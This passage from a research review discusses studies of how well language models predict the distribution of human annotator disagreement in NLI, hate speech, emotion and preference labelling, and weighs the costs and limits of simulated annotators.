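Chen and colleagues treated ChaosNLI as the truth for all of these scores because few datasets have so many votes per item. They acknowledge that its crowd is not necessarily the best or most representative source of human judgments. They also note that they did not explore other ways of training on varied labels, other measures of a distribution's shape, or the second round of VariErr judgments, which could have separated good explanations from bad ones. They expect the method to carry over to tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, but they tested it only on NLI. They could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test data in training, but they knew of no evidence for it, and VariErr's explanations came out after both models.

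In a later paper from the lab, *Threading the Needle* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues examined how much the human distributions themselves vary between groups of annotators. They found 15 items that appear in four NLI datasets with different annotators: MNLI, ChaosNLI, VariErr and LiveNLI, a smaller set with written explanations. They compared the label distributions for each item between every pair of datasets. Only 2.2% of the comparisons gave identical probabilities, while 43.3% gave the same ranking of the labels. They concluded that rankings are more stable than exact probabilities when the annotators change, and proposed comparing rankings as a complement to the distance measures.

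Four datasets form six pairs, so 15 items give 90 comparisons, of which 2 had identical probabilities and 39 had the same ranking. This difference is less striking than it looks, because identical probabilities are nearly impossible with samples this small. Four people with one label each can produce only multiples of 25%, and five people only multiples of 20%, so the two groups can match exactly only if both are unanimous. The rankings differed in the other 51 comparisons, so they are not a stable target either.

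The researchers scored rankings with two standard measures. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of labels that the model and the humans put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. Spearman's rho is based on how much each label's position differs between the two rankings. Both run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. In one test, they asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, to rank the three NLI labels directly. Adding the human explanations from VariErr raised its tau from 0.50 to 0.74, while TVD, calculated from its first-token probabilities, improved only from 0.278 to 0.245. The target in this test averaged the human labels from MNLI, ChaosNLI and VariErr, so it included labels from the people who wrote the explanations.

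Rankings don't show how strongly people disagree, which matters for research on human label variation. A crowd that splits 49, 48 and 3 has the same ranking as one that splits 97, 2 and 1, though the first is deeply divided and the second nearly unanimous. With three labels and no ties, tau can take only four values. The lab has since used rankings alongside other measures. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy, Jensen–Shannon divergence and Spearman's rho. Accuracy and closeness to the human distributions did not always go together there either. When one Qwen model wrote out its reasoning before answering MNLI items, its accuracy fell from 0.688 to 0.644, but its distributions moved closer to the human ones, as the divergence fell from 0.093 to 0.080.

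## How much of the annotators' work a model can take over

The 2024 method still depends on four people to label each item and write down their reasons, and the writing takes most of the time. Most NLI datasets contain no such explanations.

### Writing the explanations

For *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen and colleagues had the language model write the explanations. They asked it to list every possible reason the statement is true given the text, then every reason it is undetermined, then every reason it is false. They chose from these lists in two ways. Label-guided selection follows the human labels, so if three annotators chose entailment and one chose neutral, the prompt contains three explanations for entailment and one for neutral. Label-free selection uses no human labels and takes one explanation per label for every item. When a list had more explanations than they needed, they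 took the longest, though taking the first ones gave similar results. The rest of the procedure stayed the same.

In the table below, the label-guided explanations follow VariErr's four labels.

| Explanations in the prompt | Llama 3 KL | Llama 3 distance correlation | GPT-4o KL | GPT-4o distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.259 | 0.689 | 0.265 | 0.703 |
| Human | 0.238 | 0.771 | 0.187 | 0.769 |
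| Model-written, label-guided | 0.234 | 0.760 | 0.192 | 0.761 |
| Model-written, label-free | 0.295 | 0.744 | 0.252 | 0.752 |

With the same four human labels, the models' explanations did about as well as the human ones. Without human labels, the results were mixed. Llama 3's KL was worse than with no explanations, probably because the prompt gave equal support to all three labels on every item, while GPT-4o's improved slightly. Distance correlation rose for Llama 3 and GPT-4o but fell for Mixtral, from 0.593 to 0.483. RoBERTa classifiers trained on the distributions Mixtral produced with these explanations did far worse than those trained on the ones it produced without explanations.

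The most useful result for dataset makers used the five labels that some MNLI items already had. A RoBERTa classifier reached a test F1 of 0.645 when trained on soft labels derived from Llama 3's explanations, which were guided by those five labels. It reached 0.607 with the five labels alone and 0.653 with the votes of 100 people. BERT gained less, scoring 0.580 with the Llama 3 soft labels, 0.555 with the five labels and 0.609 with the 100 votes. Most MNLI items have only one label, however, so extending the method to the whole corpus would still require people to add more labels.

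Chen and colleagues also tested whether the content of the explanations matters by replacing each one with an explanation that supported the same label but came from a different item. Llama 3's KL rose from 0.234 to 0.274, which is worse than with no explanations, so the explanations need to concern the item. In training, however, much of the gain came from the labels. RoBERTa's F1 was 0.522 with no explanations, 0.599 with the right labels and irrelevant explanations, and 0.626 with relevant explanations. The 2024 experiments could not separate the effect of the labels from that of the explanations.

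Llama 3 explanations that a human annotator rejected worked about as well as those the annotator approved. The annotator reviewed 1,581 explanations for 100 items, marking whether each described the text accurately and gave a relevant reason for a label. The researchers then replaced human explanations with approved ones in one run and rejected ones in another. When they replaced at most one explanation per label, the KL was 0.240 with approved explanations and 0.237 with rejected ones. They suggest that the rejected explanations helped because they were more varied, but the difference is tiny and depends on one person's judgment and on prompts that kept over a third of the human explanations.

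A model's explanations can replace human ones in a prompt. But they are much weaker evidence of why the annotators disagreed, because the model wrote them to fit labels that people had chosen, and because explanations that a reader rejects work as well in the prompt as those a reader accepts.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many newer models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which might let them weigh several readings of a text. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen and colleagues tested seven such models on ChaosNLI, reading the first-token scores before and after the reasoning. On the MNLI items, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human distribution fell for six of the seven, although accuracy fell for five. The exception was ByteDance's Seed-OSS, whose divergence rose from 0.077 to 0.083. (These figures appear to omit the square root in the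 JSD formula, so they are not comparable with the earlier distances.)

To find out whether the improvement came from the reasoning text or from the model reading it, the researchers gave each model's reasoning to all seven models and recorded their answers. This produced a table of 49 average scores for each dataset and measure. They then split the variation in each table with an analysis of variance, which treats every score as a sum:

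*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall mean, αᵢ is the effect of the model that answers, βⱼ is the effect of the model that wrote the reasoning, and εᵢⱼ is whatever remains. Squaring and adding up each kind of effect gives its share of the total variation. The shares for the MNLI items were:

| Measure | Reasoning text | Answering model | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
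| Divergence from the human distribution | 8.7% | 83.3% | 8.1% |
| Ranking of the labels (Spearman's rho) | 13.1% | 71.1% | 15.7% |

The reasoning text accounts for almost all the variation in accuracy because it usually ends with a conclusion such as "So, A must be the correct choice", and any model that reads this will pick A. When Chen and colleagues cut the texts short, the text's share of the variation was 18% with the first seven tenths of the reasoning and 65% with the first nine tenths. With the ending included, it was 99.5%.

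The text's low share for divergence means that it mattered little which model had written the reasoning. The share reflects only differences among the seven reasoning texts, so it would have been zero if all seven had brought the models equally close to the human distribution. Reasoning still helped, since nearly every combination of text and model moved closer to that distribution.

Part of the variation attributed to the answering model may also come from simple normalisation, whose result depends on how high a model's scores are overall. When the researchers repeated the analysis with softmax, which avoids this problem, the answering model still accounted for 77.1% of the variation and the text for 13.3%. Softmax doesn't correct for differences in how widely models' scores are spread, so some of that 77.1% could still come from scale.

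### Hate speech, emotions and chatbot replies

NLI is a fairly narrow test. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) used tasks in which people's backgrounds and values matter more. The annotators had judged whether a post was hate speech, whether it expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotion, and which chatbot replies were more helpful. The researchers treated each task as a yes-or-no question, so the human distribution is one number, the share of annotators who said yes. From each of five datasets they drew 1,000 random items and 200 contested ones, on which a third to a half of the annotators were in the minority.

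They compared ordinary chat models of 8 to 671 billion parameters with DeepSeek-R1 models built on the same base models. DeepSeek trained the largest R1 by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and trained the smaller ones to imitate the largest one's reasoning. The ordinary models answered either directly or after a chain of thought. Every prompt included the original annotation guidelines and told the model to consider possible disagreement.

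The researchers either asked the models what percentage of annotators would say yes or had them predict the most likely label ten times and counted the answers. Across 120 matched comparisons, the stated percentages were closer to the human share than the counts were in 92.5% of cases on random items and 98.3% on contested ones. However, they were better at identifying the majority label in only 28.3% of the comparisons. These results show that GPT-3.5's poor performance when Pavlovic and Poesio asked it for probabilities does not rule out the approach for later models.

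The table shows the average error on the contested items, measured as the absolute difference between the predicted and human shares. The language models had no worked examples in their prompts, and their errors are averages over the five sizes. ModernBERT is a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human-labelled items.

| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | R1 models | ModernBERT |
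|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.094 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.148 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.153 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.138 |

Ordinary models with a chain of thought beat the R1 models on every task. Over all settings, including prompts with examples, the R1 models won only 18% of the matched comparisons on contested items, and making them reason longer rarely helped. In a close reading of 40 items on which R1 and its ordinary counterpart differed, R1 mostly reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer makes a model worse at predicting disagreement.

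However, the error measure on contested items favours cautious answers. The human share on these items always lies between one third and two thirds, so a fixed answer of 50% is never wrong by more than 0.167, which is lower than every language model's average error in the table. The R1 models may have larger errors only because their answers were further from 50%, which is often correct on other items. On the random items, where annotators agreed more, the R1 models came closer to the human share in 62% of comparisons.

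ModernBERT's low error on chatbot preferences probably reflects cautious predictions too. On the random items for that task, its predictions had almost no correlation (0.003) with how much people disagreed. The researchers measured disagreement as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who said yes, so it is highest when people split evenly. By this measure, human labels clearly helped on the other tasks. DeBERTa-V3, another small model trained on these labels, had correlations of 0.55 on hate speech and 0.53 on negative emotion, compared with 0.46 and 0.44 for the best language model. On chatbot preferences, its correlation was 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best language model.

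Ni and colleagues' findings on reasoning conflict less with the 2026 results from Plank's lab than they seem to. In the 2026 study, Chen and colleagues compared each reasoning model with itself, before and after it wrote its reasoning. Ni and colleagues compared models with different training. When they added a chain of thought to the ordinary models, leaving the training unchanged, the estimates improved in 70% of comparisons on contested items. Written reasoning helped in both studies, and the doubt is about the effect of the training. The 2026 study may also overstate the benefit of reasoning, because its models normally reason before answering and can do badly without it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, got 43.7% of the MNLI items right before reasoning and 67.2% after.

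The studies also used different measures. The 2026 study compared token scores for two or three options with the votes of 100 people, while the 2025 study compared stated percentages with the answers of a handful of people. Each result may not hold under the other study's conditions.

More recent models have the same difficulty with emotions. For *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 40 answers per text from four smaller models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using 28 emotion labels. The spread of a model's answers correlated only weakly with the spread of people's (0.20 to 0.24). The correlation was 0.47 for a RoBERTa model trained on human labels, although some of the test texts may have been in its training data. The models did well on emotions that people name openly, such as gratitude, and poorly on those that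 depend on context, such as approval. Qwen3-8B came closest to the human distributions on average, but Inoshita and colleagues attribute this to cautious answers.

Models seem better at identifying which texts people disagree on than at estimating the distribution of people's labels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) themselves classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models do the same with identical written rules. They then compared the models with one of the three human coders. In the studies with more reliable human coding, agreement was about 0.89 on texts where the other two coders agreed and 0.66 on texts where they didn't. The models also disagreed more with each other on texts where the coders disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues therefore propose using disagreement between models to choose which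 texts people should review.

### Variation as an end in itself

Nakamura and colleagues think such a review should first of all improve the rules. When they rewrote one vague set, chance-corrected agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) is about disagreement that better rules cannot and should not remove. Researchers used to treat label variation as noise, and more recently have treated it as a signal that can improve a model's performance. Xu and colleagues argue that datasets should preserve this variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), because it reflects the range of human values.

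Their main concern is preference data, which records people's judgments about which of several replies is best. Developers use these judgments to train chatbots. They cite a study of two such datasets that found disagreement on more than 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to error alone. But the major public datasets either have one annotator per example or merge several answers into a single label.

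Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. They advise dataset makers to define the population they want to represent, recruit by quota and through several channels, and collect information about the annotators so that later users can reweight the answers. They also repeat Plank's 2022 call to release every annotator's labels. HelpSteer2, the source of the chatbot preferences above, first appeared with only average scores, and its makers later added the individual scores. When an institution must reach a single decision, Xu and colleagues suggest recording the competing reasons alongside it, as courts do with dissenting opinions.

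The paper does not discuss simulated annotators, so any claim that they could serve this end is an inference. The main argument for them is cost. Xu and colleagues concede that their proposals are more expensive, and Chen and colleagues present model-written explanations as a way to cut annotation costs. At ChaosNLI's rate of up to $5 per item, 100 labels for each of MNLI's 433,000 items would cost about $2 million. A rough estimate of the distribution would preserve some information that a single label discards. Xu and colleagues also suggest measuring "pluralism fidelity", or how closely a model's distribution of answers matches the human one, and a good simulation would score well on this.

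A simulation adds no new people. If a model estimates 100 votes from four annotators' labels, no one has asked the other 96 people, and they cannot be recruited by quota. This matters a great deal if the purpose is to include people's views, though it matters little if the distribution is only a training signal. Pluralism fidelity cannot resolve this, because measuring it requires answers from the population that the model is supposed to represent.

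A simulation could also miss some groups more than others, though the evidence for this is still thin. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four small models with annotators who had rated offensive language. They built a profile of each model from cases where it chose a label that no annotator had. When the profiles came from three other datasets, only about 22% of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa, the largest group, were in the quarter of annotators most similar to the model. Lai and colleagues suspect a bias in the text all the models were trained on. But when the profiles came from the same dataset as the annotators, the pattern varied by model, and for Llama 3.1 8B the figure was 27%, slightly above the 25% expected by chance.

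Lai and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to the human moderators whose judgments a model is least likely to reproduce. Dataset makers could similarly use simulated variation to decide which items need more human labels and who should provide them. They would still need people to label a random sample, since a model can't flag disagreements it fails to predict.
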